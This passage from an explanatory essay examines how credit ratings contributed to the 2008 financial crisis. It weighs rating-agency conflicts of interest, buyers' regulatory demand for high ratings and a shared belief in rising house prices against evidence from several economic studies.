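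The bias disappears, however, if the issuer has to publish two ratings and investors use the lower one. When the issuer drops the lowest of three ratings, the lower of the remaining two is the middle one, which is as likely to be too low as too high. *Structured Debt Ratings* (Efing and Hau, 2013) describes using the lower of two ratings as the most common rule among institutions, and about 70 percent of the 22,359 tranches in the paper's broader data had ratings from more than one agency. Shopping among honest agencies was therefore probably a minor source of inflation. Shopping does more harm when agencies relax their standards to avoid being dropped, because then all the available ratings are too high.

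### Better ratings for better customers

Efing and Hau tested whether agencies favored the issuers that brought them the most business. They studied 726 European deals from 1999 to 2011, counting a structured security and all its tranches as one deal. Many deals were rated by more than one agency, so the sample contained 1,501 pairs of a deal and an agency.

They first needed a single score for all the ratings in a deal. Letter grades cannot be averaged, so they estimated how much extra yield investors typically demanded for each grade. Compared with a AAA tranche, this was 26.4 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) for an A tranche and 78 for a BBB tranche. A deal divided equally between A and BBB tranches therefore scores 52.2, the average of the two. A lower score means better ratings. If another agency rates the BBB half BBB+ instead, the score falls to 49.1.

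The economists then compared the scores with how much structured-finance business the issuer gave each agency. They controlled for risk using the share of loans in arrears after nine months, cash reserves, guarantees and other measures. They also compared each issuer's results across agencies, so that an issuer's general quality or reputation could not explain the result. Issuers got better ratings from the agencies to which they gave more business. A two-standard-deviation increase in shared business went with a score 75 percent lower, or 9 basis points for an average deal.

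The published version of the study, Efing and Hau (2015), covers 672 deals, 52 of them North American. It estimates that one standard deviation more business was associated with a 41 percent lower score, or about 4 basis points. The 41 percent is a difference in logarithms, which converts to a decrease of about 34 percent. The pattern held for all three agencies and was strongest in complex deals and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006. In the 2013 version, the economists could not detect it outside those years.

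Four basis points is a small benefit, about what an issuer gains if 5 percent of a deal is rated AAA instead of BBB. But the study only compares how an agency treated its best customers with how it treated its others, so it would miss any ratings inflation that all of them received equally. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since an issuer might bring more business to an agency because the agency's methods happened to suit its products, though that would still be a form of ratings shopping. Nearly all the deals studied were European, while the worst losses came from American mortgage CDOs.

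Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, came closer to measuring rating inflation in absolute terms. They compared the ratings of 916 CDOs with the results of the rating agency's own model. An earlier draft, Griffin and Tang (2009), reports that the AAA portion of a CDO was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied, and that 84 percent of the agency's adjustments were upward. These adjustments made very different pools look more alike. For the fifth of CDOs that did worst in the model, the AAA portion was 42.6 percent under the model and 69.4 percent after the agency's adjustments. For the fifth that did best, it was about 85 percent, and the agency added almost nothing.

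Griffin and Tang found that features that could justify departing from the agency's model, such as a CDO's experienced manager or outside insurance, did not explain the agency's adjustments. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades, which suggests that analysts were not correcting for strengths the model had missed. More than 90 percent of the AAA tranches issued before April 2007 met only the agency's default standard for AA. Griffin and Tang estimate that the AAA tranches would have averaged BBB if the agency had followed both its model and its standards.

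Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, also found a discrepancy within a single agency. The department that rated new CDOs, whose work brought in new business, made more favorable assumptions than the department that monitored the same CDOs afterwards. CDOs that received more favorable assumptions from the rating department were more likely to be downgraded later.

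Structured securities were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and they defaulted far more often than other debts with comparable ratings. These results come from a study of Moody's ratings from 1980 to 2010 by Cornaggia and colleagues, which Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* summarizes. The pattern fits the issuer-pays explanation, but structured securities were also newer and harder to rate, so honest error could explain it too.

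### What agency staff knew

Bias can be unconscious, since an analyst under pressure to keep a client may sincerely find the optimistic assumption more convincing. But *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a Senate subcommittee report, concluded from internal e-mails and testimony that Moody's and S&P had known between 2004 and 2007 about mortgage fraud, careless lending and unsustainable house prices, and had not adequately included them in their models. By 2006 both agencies had revised the models to make them more accurate, but they did not use the new versions to re-examine securities they had already rated, so buyers continued to see the old grades. The report also found that the drive for market share had affected ratings, and that the agencies had too few staff despite record profits.

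The US Justice Department later made similar claims in a lawsuit against S&P. Its complaint cites a July 2004 memorandum on how S&P set its criteria for structured finance. According to the memorandum, staff discussing the criteria should consult the "Client Value Managers," who managed the commercial relationship with issuers. Commercial staff could thus influence the standards themselves, and a change in standards affects every later deal.

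S&P's president, Deven Sharma, told a House committee in October 2008 that the SEC had found no evidence that S&P had compromised its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang, in a 2009 draft, considered this broadly correct, since the SEC had examined more than two million e-mails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In one, an analyst worried that her firm's model missed half of a deal's risk.

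An analyst could also know that many borrowers had lied about their incomes and still believe that the junior tranches would absorb the losses and protect the AAA tranches. The documents support the charge that the agencies ignored warnings and delayed bad news, but they do not show that staff generally expected the AAA tranches to fail. The clearest case of knowing misconduct is still the Moody's committee vote on CPDOs.

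### Ratings as permission to take risk

On this view, regulation led buyers to demand high ratings whether or not they trusted them. Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in 1999 that rating agencies sell a "regulatory license" as well as information about whether a debtor will repay. The license is the right to hold a security, or to hold it with less capital, that comes with a high enough rating. If investors paid only for information, an agency with a record of bad ratings would lose customers. But the license keeps its value even when the information is worthless, because banks and insurers must follow the rules whatever they think of the rating.

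Moody's profits after the crisis offer a partial test of this view. Pagano and Volpin report that its earnings fell from a peak of $1,439 million in 2007 to $683 million by the third quarter of 2009. Its return on assets was then the lowest in almost seven years, but still 40 percent, compared with 6 percent at Reuters, a publisher of financial data. One might expect such a public failure to do more damage to a business that sells information. However, Moody's corporate bond ratings had held up much better, and investors may still have valued those for their information.

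Charles Calomiris, an economist at Columbia University, placed more of the responsibility on the buyers. In his account, the institutions that bought structured securities wanted inflated ratings, and the agencies supplied them. A generous AAA rating let a regulated institution earn the yield of a risky security while holding only the capital required for a safe one. It also protected the manager who chose the security, who could cite the rating if the investment failed. Calomiris doubted that having investors rather than issuers pay for ratings would help, because the agencies would then depend for their income on institutions that also wanted inflated ratings.

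Coffee accepts part of this argument. Fund managers compete for clients on returns, which makes risky securities with high ratings attractive, and they dislike downgrades that force them to sell. He also argues that institutions used ratings to protect themselves from legal liability for bad investments.

Marcus Opp, Christian Opp and Milton Harris built a formal model of this idea in 2013. Buyers in their model are rational, so ratings can't fool them on average. The agency decides how much to spend on information, and regulation gives a benefit to anyone who holds a highly rated security. A small benefit may make ratings more or less informative, depending on the mix of securities. If the benefit is large enough, the agency stops collecting information and gives high ratings freely, because the regulatory benefit of a high rating is then worth more than the information a rating could provide.

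A simplified example shows why. Suppose issuers can produce 100 securities at a cost of $96 each. Half will repay $100 and half will repay $90, and only an agency that spends $1 on each security can tell which is which. Buyers know these proportions and can see whether the agency has done the work. The rules make a AAA label worth an extra b dollars to whoever holds the security, and the agency collects the whole gain from each sale as its fee. It has two options:

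- Study all 100 and label only the 50 good ones AAA: profit = 50 × (100 + b − 96) − 100 = 100 + 50b
- Study none and label all 100 AAA: profit = 100 × (95 + b − 96) = 100b − 100

| Value of the AAA label under the rules (b) | Profit if the agency studies | Profit if it labels everything AAA |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $100 | −$100 |
| $2 | $200 | $100 |
| $4 | $300 | $300 |
| $6 | $400 | $500 |

Without the rule, the agency earns money only by being informative. Once the rule makes the label worth more than $4 to buyers, the agency earns more by approving everything. If the label is worth $6, buyers pay $101 for a security that they know will repay $95 on average. They are not deceived, but the rule has still led issuers to produce 50 securities that cost more than they repay.

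The model also predicts more rating inflation where accurate ratings are expensive to produce, which fits Efing and Hau's finding that the largest favors went to the most complex deals. In the model, it matters less that issuers pay, since the agency would have the same motive if buyers paid the fee. Cole and Cooley, in *Credit ratings and regulatory risk weights*, argue that the main problem is the government's use of ratings for regulation and that critics of issuer-pays have focused on the wrong problem.

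A weakness of the argument is that rules had rewarded high corporate bond ratings for decades without similar inflation. Its defenders can reply that a company cannot easily redesign itself to earn a AAA rating, while a bank can divide a pool of mortgages so that most of it qualifies. Ratings that satisfied the rules were therefore much easier to produce in structured finance. Even so, the rules cannot explain demand for these securities from investors they did not cover.

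### The German banks

The securities that banks bought can show whether they used ratings in this way. *Reaching for Yield in the ABS Market* (Efing 2020) uses confidential data from the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, on the asset-backed securities (ABS) that German banks held from 2007 to 2012. ABS are a broad group of structured securities that includes RMBS. Most research on banks and securitization concerns the securities banks sold, but Efing could see how each bank chose among the ones on offer.

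His test compares securities that had the same capital requirement but paid different yields. For example, two AAA securities might each require $1.6 million of capital per $100 million held. One pays 0.3 percentage points above the bank's cost of borrowing, and the other pays 0.8 points above it because it is more likely to fail in a recession. On $100 million of the first, the bank earns $300,000 a year, a 19 percent return on capital. On the same amount of the second, it earns $800,000, a 50 percent return. A bank that treats all AAA securities as equally safe would choose the second, and so would a bank that sees the extra risk but has little capital and wants the highest return on it.

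Efing found that German banks favored the securities with the highest yields for a given capital requirement. Investors demanded higher yields for the risk of failure in a downturn, but ratings did not fully reflect that risk, so the banks could take on a lot of it without holding more capital.

The banks with the least capital to spare concentrated most heavily on securities that required little capital and were likely to fail together in a recession. This exposed the banks least able to absorb losses to the same downturn. The securities they bought later had more loans in arrears, more downgrades and larger falls in value. Efing looked for evidence of other explanations, such as differences in the banks' sophistication or reasons for sellers to keep their own products, and found none.

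If naive trust had been the main cause, less sophisticated banks should have made the worst choices, and a bank's distance from its capital minimum should have mattered less. The finding about capital is therefore the strongest evidence for the buyer-demand explanation. But a bank that chose the higher yield may have known it was taking more risk without knowing how much more. The data also begin in 2007, when the boom was nearly over, and cover only one country's banks.

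### Who was deceived

The explanations disagree about who held a false belief, and so about whether better information would have prevented the losses.

| Explanation | Who was deceived | Would better information have changed purchases? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reliance | Buyers, and often the agencies themselves | Yes |
| Issuer-pays | Buyers | Yes, if it had reached them |
| Buyer demand | Few buyers, but perhaps their supervisors and owners | Not much, as long as the rules still used the ratings |

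In a study discussed in the 2013 version of Efing and Hau's paper, He and colleagues found that investors demanded higher yields on mortgage securities from large issuers, whose ratings were the most suspect. This suggests that buyers partly recognized that the agencies favored these issuers. Alternatively, the large issuers' securities may have been more exposed to recessions, a risk for which investors would have demanded higher yields anyway.

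Griffin and Tang's comparison of the two departments suggests the opposite. They found that the yields on new CDOs did not reflect the rating department's more favorable assumptions. Buyers could not see those assumptions, so they could hardly have demanded higher yields because of them. Together, the two studies suggest that buyers were generally suspicious of certain sellers but could not tell which ratings were wrong.

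The agencies did encourage trust. In 2007 S&P assured investors that a AAA structured security should have the same credit quality as a AAA corporate bond. Goldman Sachs chief executive Lloyd Blankfein later wrote that too many institutions had "simply outsourced their risk management" to the agencies. Goldman had sold many of these securities, so he had an interest in blaming the buyers' carelessness.

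Simple deceit does not easily explain the largest losses. Citigroup and Merrill Lynch dealt with the agencies on the ratings of their CDOs and still kept many of the senior tranches. If they had knowingly obtained false ratings to cheat their customers, they would have had little reason to keep so much of the product. The capital rules are one possible reason in Citigroup's case. Another is that the banks believed the tranches were safe.

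People in the same bank may also have believed different things about a rating. A trader with a bonus at stake could know that a AAA tranche was riskier than its rating and use the rating as permission to buy it. The executives who approved the position could still have trusted the rating, as the testimony of Citigroup's chief executive suggests. The incentive and trust explanations would then both be true of the same bank.

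The choice of remedy depends on whether buyers were deceived by inflated ratings or wanted them. Pagano and Volpin, who emphasize naive buyers, would make investors pay for ratings and require issuers to publish full data on the underlying loans. Buyers who wanted inflated ratings would have little use for the data, and only a change in the rules would affect them. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress tried to reduce both the agencies' conflicts of interest and the regulatory use of ratings. Coffee doubts that more competition between agencies would help, because issuers could use it to demand even easier standards.

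### A biased source still makes its users err together

Defenders of the shared-reliance view can accept most of the evidence that the issuer-pays model biased ratings. Bias may explain why the ratings were wrong, but not why so many institutions were wrong together. If each bank had relied on a different adviser, one adviser's conflict of interest would have hurt only its own clients. Because the banks all used the same three agencies, a conflict of interest at those agencies affected nearly everyone.

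Bias also makes shared reliance more dangerous than random error does, because it concentrates the mistakes. If an agency overrates whatever its most profitable clients sell, and those clients all sell mortgage securities, the overrated securities are all in one market and fail together. A second agency's rating gives little protection when that agency depends on the same clients, and Efing and Hau found favoritism at all three agencies.

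The reply is weaker against the buyer-demand explanation. The German banks that crowded into the same securities may not have shared any false belief. A bank could have done its own careful analysis, concluded that a AAA security was risky, and bought it anyway because the capital requirement was low. The capital rule made the banks' portfolios alike, and more independent opinions about the securities would not have made them differ.

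But supervisors relied on the ratings because their capital rules used them. Even if every buyer had known that the ratings were inflated, the banks would have had too little capital, because the official calculation used the ratings without correcting for the inflation.

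## The view that nearly everyone misjudged housing, with or without ratings

A third explanation is that lenders, investors, rating agencies and home buyers all expected house prices to keep rising. On this view, institutions made the same mistake because they shared this belief, which the ratings also reflected, and they would have been just as exposed without the ratings.

Foote, Gerardi and Willen, then economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of Boston and Atlanta, make the fullest case for this view in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (2012). They argue that borrowers and investors acted sensibly given what they believed about house prices, and they reject the popular story that mortgage insiders deceived both groups. When a borrower stops paying, the lender can sell the house, and if its price has risen enough, the lender loses nothing. An investor who expects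 steep price rises therefore has little reason to care about the borrower's income or credit history.

Investors also knew what kind of loans they were buying. Issuers gave each loan a code for how thoroughly the lender had checked the borrower's finances, such as SIVA for "stated income, verified assets." They published monthly data on every loan in a pool, and most investors had a commercial program, Intex, that calculated what each tranche would receive if a given share of the loans failed.

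### What the banks' analysts expected

In August 2005, analysts at Lehman Brothers published loss forecasts for a pool of new subprime loans under five assumptions about house prices.

| Annual change in house prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|
| +11% throughout | 15% | 1.4% |
| +8% throughout | 15% | 3.2% |
| Slowing to +5% by the end of 2005 | 50% | 5.6% |
| 0% for three years, then +5% | 15% | 11.1% |
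| −5% for three years, then +5% | 5% | 17.1% |

The analysts called the last scenario "meltdown" and warned that it would cause massive losses on all but the highest-rated tranches, but they gave it only a 1 in 20 chance. Weighting each scenario by its probability gave an expected loss of 6 percent. By 2012, the forecast loss on a group of securities made up largely of loans from the same months was about 22 percent.

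Most of the error came from the low probability the analysts gave to a meltdown. If they had been certain of one, they would have forecast a loss of 17.1 percent, which closes 11 of the 16 percentage points between their expected loss and the later figure. Their worst case was also too mild. It assumed that prices would fall by about 14 percent in total, but prices in 20 large metropolitan areas eventually fell by more than 30 percent. The analysts did understand well how losses depended on house prices.

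Analysts elsewhere held similar views. In 2005, UBS gave a presentation on subprime securities subtitled "It's (Almost) All About Home Prices." JPMorgan's analysts kept expecting a recovery after prices had begun to fall. Their September 2007 report was titled "Near bottom on HPA" (house price appreciation), and their November report began with "UGLY!"

Even Lehman's middle scenario was optimistic by historical standards. The economist Robert Shiller had calculated that American house prices rose by less than 1 percent a year after inflation between 1890 and 2004. However, Lehman sold mortgage securities, so its analysts had a reason to publish optimistic probabilities whatever they privately thought. What people in the business did with their own money would be better evidence of what they believed.

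### What securitization staff did with their own homes

In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) looked for such evidence in property records. They took the names of 400 people who worked in mortgage securitization from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in early 2006, and traced their home purchases and sales. Most were middle managers, such as traders and vice presidents, whose jobs involved pricing these securities.

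The economists compared the securitization staff with two groups of 400 people who had no special knowledge of housing. The first group was equity analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders. They worked for similar financial firms, and their incomes had also risen during the boom. The second was lawyers outside real estate law, whom the economists matched to the staff by age and location.

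If the securitization staff had foreseen a crash, they should have sold homes between 2004 and 2006, or at least avoided buying more, but they did neither.

| | Securitization staff | Equity analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 owners, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| Second homes or more expensive replacements bought, per 100 owners, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Return from trading homes, compared with keeping those owned in 2000 (percentage points, to 2010) | −3.8 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

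After adjusting for age and for owning several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the securitization staff bought 6.8 more homes per 100 owners in 2005 than the equity analysts did. The difference between the securitization staff and the lawyers was smaller and could have been due to chance. Staff at firms that sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than staff at firms that bought them, the opposite of what we would expect if the sellers had known a crash was coming. Securitization staff sold somewhat more homes in 2007 and 2008, but the extra sales seem to have come mainly from people who had lost their jobs.

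Executives also had their own money at risk. Foote and colleagues point out that Bear Stearns executives had invested heavily in two of the firm's hedge funds, which suffered enormous losses on subprime securities in 2007. They also consider the Dodd-Frank Act's rule that makes lenders keep 5 percent of the risk of certain mortgages. If the rule had applied to the $791 billion of subprime loans made in 2006 and 2007, lenders would have kept about $40 billion of the loans and lost roughly $14 billion on them. Eight firms each lost more than that total on mortgages without any such rule.

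The home purchases are good evidence that these managers did not know a national crash was coming, but weaker evidence of what they thought of the securities. A trader could think a particular pool of subprime loans was terrible and still expect prices in his own suburb to rise. Cheng and colleagues also could not see whether anyone had hedged, for example by betting against the shares of homebuilders. And the records do not show why the managers were confident. People who worked with AAA mortgage securities every day may have been optimistic partly because of the ratings.

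### Why AAA mortgage securities held up and AAA CDOs did not

If the agencies' main mistake was an ordinary one about house prices, their ratings should otherwise look reasonable, and for RMBS they largely do. Lenders issued about $5.8 trillion of RMBS without a government-backed guarantee between 1987 and 2013, according to the NBER summary. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) puts the average loss on the AAA-rated ones at 2.3 percent. Its figures by loan type, quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018), show losses of 0.42 percent on subprime AAA securities and 2.2 percent on prime ones, which were backed by loans to borrowers with better credit.

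Subprime AAA securities could do better because they had more protection. The junior tranches often made up more than 20 percent of a subprime pool. If lenders recover half of each loan after foreclosure, 40 percent of borrowers can lose their homes before the AAA tranche loses money. Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the agencies misrated AAA securities only modestly. In a passage that Binder (2018) quotes, they suggest that some standard accounts of the crisis were "created in the heat of the moment."

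These small losses are compatible with the collapse of CDOs because the two products held different parts of the same pools. Suppose the AAA tranche of a mortgage pool loses money only after the pool's losses exceed 20 percent, and a BBB tranche takes the losses between 6 and 9 percent. In Lehman's middle scenario, where the pool loses 5.6 percent, both tranches are repaid in full. If the pool loses 11.1 percent, the BBB tranche is worthless and the AAA tranche loses nothing. At 22 percent, the AAA tranche loses 2 of every 80 dollars, or 2.5 percent.

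Suppose a bank builds a CDO from the BBB tranches of a hundred such pools. If every pool loses 11.1 percent, every BBB tranche becomes worthless, and so does the whole CDO, including its AAA tranche. The actual results were nearly as extreme. Foote and colleagues report that, among securities issued in 2006, investors lost money on less than 10 percent of AAA tranches of RMBS and on about 90 percent of AAA tranches of mortgage CDOs.

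AAA RMBS could also trade at very low prices in 2008 and still have small eventual losses. The losses depended on repayments over many years, while the prices depended on what buyers feared and could afford at the time. In 2008, nobody knew how far house prices would fall. Foote and colleagues add that firms knew the financial system faced hundreds of billions of dollars in losses but did not know which firms would bear them, so they stopped trading with each other.

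The CDO ratings are harder to explain by a shared belief about house prices. Lehman's analysts gave a 5 percent chance to a meltdown, which would have caused massive losses on BBB tranches in most subprime pools at once. They gave a further 15 percent chance to three years of flat prices, which would have been enough to wipe out a CDO made of tranches like those in the example. Even on these optimistic probabilities, a CDO made of BBB tranches had at least a 5 percent chance of disaster, and perhaps 20 percent, compared with Fitch's ten-year default rate of 0.19 percent for AAA corporate bonds. An investor who shared Lehman's optimism about housing could still have seen that the CDO did not deserve a AAA rating.

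Foote and colleagues trace the mistake to how banks and agencies divided the work. Mortgage analysts modeled individual loans, so they could calculate how a national fall in house prices would make borrowers default together, even without a recent example. CDO analysts worked separately and did not model the loans. They used past market data, including the cost of insuring BBB tranches against default, to estimate how those tranches would behave together. Large numbers of BBB tranches had never failed together, so the data implied a low correlation.

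Mortgage analysts at UBS published reports showing that even a small fall in house prices would wipe out BBB tranches, while the bank was issuing and buying CDOs made of those tranches. Foote and colleagues do not know why the warning did not reach the people who needed it. They suggest that nobody listened to the mortgage analysts, or that the analysts had little incentive to speak up.

The economists also doubt that the issuer-pays model explains the difference, since issuers paid for the ratings of both products. This argument is not decisive, because Efing and Hau found that agencies favored their best customers most in complex deals, and CDOs were more complex than RMBS. In any case, the banks' CDO analysts made the same error as the agencies' analysts. They may have learned the method from the agencies, whose software CDO underwriters could use for free, or both groups may have carried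 it over from CDOs of corporate bonds, where past correlations had been a good guide.

### The investors who bet on a fall

A few investors did expect house prices to fall. John Paulson, a hedge fund manager, bought billions of dollars of insurance against defaults on subprime securities in 2006 and 2007 and made $15 billion. Neither he nor his colleague Paolo Pellegrini had ever traded mortgages. They had noticed that house prices had risen 1.4 percent a year after inflation from 1975 to 2000, and more than 7 percent a year over the next five years. Prices would have to drop almost 40 percent to return to the earlier trend.

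Michael Burry, a medical doctor who ran a smaller fund called Scion Capital, made almost $1 billion with a similar strategy. He read dozens of prospectuses, the legal documents that describe a security to its buyers, and looked for the worst pools of loans to bet against.

Paulson and Burry both relied on public information, so other investors could have reached the same conclusion. This is strong evidence against any claim that the danger was impossible to see, but the two men's success does not show that ratings stopped everyone else from seeing it. Foote and colleagues cite Paulson in support of their view because he differed from the market mainly in his beliefs about house prices. Burry supports that view less clearly, since he also did the kind of loan-by-loan checking that a buyer who trusted ratings might skip.

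Two winners are also a poor guide to what careful analysis would usually have found. In any market, some people bet on a crash, and we remember the ones who were right. One potential investor became less interested in Paulson's fund because the best-known mortgage specialists were far more positive about subprime. Those specialists were well able to do their own analysis, and it did not make them pessimistic.

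Someone had to take the other side of these bets. In Abacus, a 2007 deal arranged by Goldman Sachs, Paulson bet against a collection of BBB subprime securities, and the banks IKB and ABN AMRO bet on them. The offering documents identified every security, so a buyer could look up the loans behind each one. The SEC later charged Goldman with fraud, alleging that it had not properly told buyers that Paulson had helped choose the securities.

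### Where the common belief came from

Foote and colleagues say they cannot explain why the bubble began. They speculate that low interest rates and the fall in share prices after 2000 first pushed house prices up, and that buyers then expected prices to keep rising, which kept them rising for a while. This account does not rule out that the ratings helped create that expectation.

Credit Slips' *Why Housing?* (2012) argues that the bubble came from the shift toward mortgage securities that private firms issued without a federal or government-sponsored guarantor. Intermediaries could exploit investors' lack of information about the loans for short-term gain. If this is right, ratings may have contributed indirectly. AAA ratings attracted money to mortgages, the money pushed up house prices, and rising prices kept defaults low, which made the ratings look accurate. Home buyers who knew nothing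 about these securities would then have been optimistic partly because of the ratings.

Foote and colleagues reply that the supposed causes were too old to explain a boom after 2002. Lenders had sold mortgages to distant investors for decades, and by 1990 roughly a third of the loans that Fannie Mae insured had little or no documentation of the borrower's finances. They also argue that buyers who know they lack information normally offer less or walk away, as they would with a used car whose odometer is broken. Investors instead bought more, which suggests that they expected rising prices to protect them.

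The reply works better against securitization in general than against ratings. A buyer may still pay full price for a car with a broken odometer if a trusted mechanic has certified the mileage, and the agencies similarly vouched for RMBS. By Foote and colleagues' own figures, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac bought between 30 and 40 percent of subprime RMBS in most of the boom years, and they could buy only AAA tranches. Without AAA ratings, they would have had to stay out of the market, though nobody knows how much of their money other investors would have replaced.

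A shared belief also does not settle who was responsible for the damage. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that home buyers had no good way to forecast house prices and should not have had to stake several times their wealth on them. It argues that the similar mistakes of professional investors do not excuse the regulators of the mortgage market.

### Telling a shared source from a shared belief

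People who followed the same housing news but depended less on ratings should have made the same mistake if the belief was the cause, and done better if the ratings were.

A bank that lends to a home buyer and keeps the loan does not need an agency's rating. On the eve of the crisis, American banks and thrifts had about $4.2 trillion at stake in housing, according to a table reprinted by Foote and colleagues. Around $2.9 trillion was in mortgages and home equity loans that they held directly, compared with $473 billion in CDOs and AAA mortgage securities without a government-backed guarantee. Banks therefore took most of their housing risk without ratings, which favors the shared-belief view. But banks have always held mortgages, so the amounts alone do not show that they made a mistake. A proper test would compare how far lending standards fell on the loans banks kept and on those they sold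 into rated securities.

A preliminary version of *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2012) found that real estate lawyers did better in their own home transactions than securitization managers. This is slight evidence against the view that nearly everyone misjudged housing with or without ratings, because the lawyers followed the same housing market but their work did not center on rated securities. The lawyers may, however, have done better for other reasons, such as experience in buying property.

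The most direct comparison would be between institutions that relied on ratings to different degrees, but a bank that relied less on them may also have had more capital or better staff. Changes in the agencies' methods could help with this problem. When Moody's adopted new assumptions for many structured products in 2004, the outlook for house prices did not change on the same day. If investors bought more of the securities whose ratings improved, but not more of similar securities whose ratings stayed the same, a general belief about housing could not explain the difference.

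## Did ratings weaken investors' own analysis?

The shared-reliance view assumes that institutions would have examined mortgage securities more carefully without ratings. Investors in RMBS had monthly data on every loan and software to analyze it. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a fund analyzed the data, because funds keep their research private. Economists have therefore looked for signs of research in the yields that buyers demanded. Bank supervisors asked firms directly how they had valued their holdings.

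### Testing whether buyers relied only on ratings

Suppose two CDO tranches have the same BBB rating, but the mortgages behind one are worse. Buyers who go by the rating will accept the same yield on both. Buyers who study the mortgages will demand more for the weaker tranche, perhaps 3 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate instead of 2. If enough buyers do this work well, then among tranches with the same rating, those that paid more at issue should later do worse. A simple version of the test uses the equation

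later losses = a + b × rating + c × yield spread + error

The yield spread is the extra interest over the benchmark. An economist uses past data to estimate b, which measures what the rating predicts, and c, which measures what the yield adds. If c is zero, the rating is a "sufficient statistic", meaning that knowing the yield does not improve a forecast based on the rating. In that case, there is no sign that buyers knew anything the agencies had missed.

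Mählmann (2012), in *Did investors outsource their risk analysis to rating agencies?*, studied 3,254 floating-rate tranches from 617 CDOs backed by other structured securities. Across the whole sample, yields at issue predicted later performance even after controlling for ratings, so some buyers had considered more than the rating.

However, this information came only from tranches rated below AAA and, to a lesser extent, from the lowest-ranking AAA tranches. The yields on super senior tranches, the AAA tranches that take losses after all the others, predicted nothing. In later deals and in deals with more complex pools, yields predicted less and followed the ratings more closely. Buyers therefore distinguished less between tranches with the same rating as the products became harder to understand. Mählmann concludes that investors in these deals, especially in the AAA tranches, had avoided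 the expense of checking what they bought.

Yields could also be uninformative for other reasons. Most AAA CDO tranches from 2006 lost money, so few late deals had good outcomes that yields could have distinguished from the bad ones. Careful buyers who expected house prices to keep rising would have judged almost every super senior tranche nearly riskless and accepted similar yields on all of them. The banks that arranged CDOs also kept many of these tranches, and no outside buyer had to agree to the yields on those.

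### Evidence from mortgage securities

RMBS avoid one of these problems because losses were not nearly universal among their AAA tranches. According to *Lemons and CDOs* (Faltin-Traeger and Mayer, 2012), the economist Manuel Adelino found a similar pattern in RMBS in 2009. After he controlled for ratings, yields often helped to predict downgrades, but not for AAA securities, which made up most of the market. An earlier study by Faltin-Traeger, Mayer and a colleague found that buyers sometimes drew the wrong distinctions. If anything, they demanded slightly higher yields on securities from the sponsors with the best credit ratings, although agencies were least likely to downgrade those securities.

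Echeverry (2017) disputes that AAA buyers were the problem. He calculated the default correlation implied by the market prices of mortgage securities and found that it predicted downgrades, but how well depended on how fully borrowers' finances were documented. Junior tranche prices were no more informative than AAA prices, whether a deal had full documentation or little. This suggests that buyers of both AAA and junior tranches judged risk poorly when they lacked good data.

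AAA buyers also considered more than the grade. Fabozzi, Nawas and Vink (2017) studied senior AAA tranches of European RMBS from before 2007 and found that investors demanded higher yields on securities with more ratings. Buyers worried about rating shopping should have done the opposite, because they would be most suspicious when an issuer published only one or two ratings. Investors may have taken extra ratings as a sign of a riskier or more complicated product.

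Evidence from the CDO market gives some support to that suspicion. Faltin-Traeger and Mayer compared the securities in 528 CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007 with others in a database of more than 84,000. The securities inside CDOs had paid higher yields at issue, so buyers had seen some of the extra risk. They were also more likely to have ratings from all three agencies. The worst performers were securities that appeared in both ordinary CDOs and synthetic ones, which use credit default swaps to track securities they do not own. These averaged 2.5 ratings, compared with 2.1 for a typical security outside a CDO.

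Securities inside CDOs suffered downgrades at least twice as severe as those of other securities with the same initial rating. When the economists also controlled for yield and many other observable features, the downgrades were still at least 50 percent worse. A CDO buyer who had studied those features would therefore have seen part of the danger but missed much of it.

Larry Cordell and colleagues, whose work Faltin-Traeger and Mayer also summarize, found that yield was the main factor in whether CDO managers bought a security. A manager who bought the highest-yielding securities at each rating would tend to collect those that other investors trusted least. The higher yields on these securities were a warning, but on Mählmann's evidence, the yields on the super senior tranches built from them were not.

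### When research stops being worth its cost

Relying on a rating can be reasonable if the rating is informative. *MBS Ratings and the Mortgage Credit Boom* (Ashcraft, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Vickery, 2010) found that ratings of mortgage-backed securities were somewhat informative. When the mortgages in a deal were riskier, a smaller share of the deal received high ratings.

Suppose an investor is considering buying a $10 million security. A good security will earn $200,000 more than a safe bond, and a bad one will lose $2 million. The investor can pay $50,000 to find out for certain which it is. The table shows the average result per security for an investor who buys without research and for one who researches each security and buys only the good ones.

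| Share of securities that are bad | Buys without research | Researches first |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (no ratings available) | −$240,000 | $110,000 |
| 2% (AAA securities, accurate ratings) | $156,000 | $146,000 |
| 10% (AAA securities, after ratings get worse) | −$20,000 | $130,000 |

Without ratings, the investor has to do research or stay out of the market. With ratings, if only 2 percent of AAA securities are bad, research costs $50,000 and prevents an average loss of $40,000, so a sensible investor stops doing it. The investor also earns more than without ratings, $156,000 instead of $110,000. If the agencies' standards then slip and 10 percent of AAA securities are bad, research would be well worth its cost, but an investor who has given it up may not discover this until the losses arrive.

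In this example, research is worthwhile when more than 2.5 percent of the securities are bad, and that threshold rises with the cost of research. A CDO held many securities, each backed by its own pool of loans, so checking a CDO thoroughly cost far more than checking a single RMBS. This could explain why yields contained less information in complex deals. The poor loan documentation described in Echeverry's study would have had a similar effect.

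The argument is much weaker for large banks. If the investor buys $1 billion of the same security, $50,000 of research prevents an average loss of $4 million, even when only 2 percent of AAA securities are bad. A local council or a small pension fund could reasonably decide that checking was too expensive, but a bank with tens of billions of dollars in CDOs could do so only if it believed the risk was practically zero.

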